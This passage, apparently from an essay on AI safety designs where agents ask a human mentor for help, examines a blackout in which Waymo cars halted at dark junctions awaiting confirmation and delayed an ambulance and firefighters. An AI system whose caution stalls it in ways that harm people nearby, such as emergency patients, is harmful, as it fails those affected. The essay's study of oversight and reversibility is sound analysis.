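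The theorems about mentors don't rule this out, because they limit how many questions an agent asks over a long run, not how many arrive at the same time. Cars with the same software and training will tend to find the same things unfamiliar, so their questions can arrive together even if each car averages only one a day. A blackout, for example, presents all of them with the same problem on the same evening. Sharing answers might help with a general question, such as how to treat a dark signal, but whether a particular junction is clear depends on the traffic there at that moment.

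The wait also affected emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. The city's emergency dispatchers also struggled to get help. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

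Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". That fits Waymo's account. Asking before crossing a dark junction is sensible for one car with an assistant free to answer, but hundreds of Waymo cars were waiting for the same small group of people. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023, by contrast, did harm because it moved before anyone could advise it.

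Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and says they worked during smaller outages. It is now giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars should then request confirmation less often, but their own rule will have to be safe where a person used to check it. The 7,000 crossings are useful evidence for the rule. But even if all of them were uneventful and none needed a person's help, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as one in 2,300 crossings, at the 95 percent confidence level.

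### When the agent knows more than the mentor

Money can partly solve the problems of speed and staffing. An agent whose plans the mentor can't understand is a harder case. All three theoretical designs avoid the weakness of permission prompts because the mentor chooses an action and never has to judge the agent's proposal.

Relying on a mentor limits how much the agent can use abilities the mentor lacks, such as the ability to design a chemical process that no engineer would have thought of. Plaut and colleagues' agent only aims to match its mentor. Kosoy's agent can outperform an advisor by choosing the advisor's best actions more consistently, but it delegates rather than take an action it can't confirm the advisor might take. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't do anything the mentor would never do.

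If the company wants to use the new process anyway, somebody has to decide whether it is safe. If the mentor decides, she becomes an overseer who approves proposals, and the theorems no longer apply. She could ask for evidence about the new process from a small trial or an independent analysis, but her ability to run the old process safely doesn't show that the new one is safe.

### Acceptable answers and safe places to wait

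A defender of mentors can reply that many of these worries rest on too high a standard. The mentor only has to find an acceptable action in a new situation, not the best one, and that is often easy. For example, a mentor who knows little about databases and has never seen a particular one can still safely tell an agent to check with the database's owner before deleting it, though the agent loses some time.

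The reply is convincing where a cautious answer exists and the mentor can recognise it, but it is weaker in an emergency. Leaving a bleeding patient alone is dangerous, even if the mentor advises it because she recognises that she doesn't know how to treat the patient.

If a mentor is slow to answer, the agent could limit itself to steps it can undo while it waits. For example, a coding agent that works on a separate copy of a program loses little even if the answer takes an hour.

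Asking for help works only if the agent knows which steps are reversible and for whom. Stopping at a dark junction is reversible for a car, which can drive on later, but not for the patient in an ambulance behind it, who can't get the lost minutes back.

An agent can sometimes make waiting safer by asking early. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that learns the traffic lights are out at a junction 300 metres ahead has 20 seconds to reach it. If the car asks for help immediately and answers usually take ten seconds, it should know what to do in time. If no answer has come after ten seconds, it still has 150 metres to turn off or find somewhere to park. During the blackout, Waymo eventually paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

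Asking for help therefore still requires a safe seed, though perhaps a much smaller one. The car needs somewhere to wait and a safe way to get there, but not a policy certified for every junction in a blackout. Whoever certifies that plan also has to know how long the wait might last when every other car is requesting help too.
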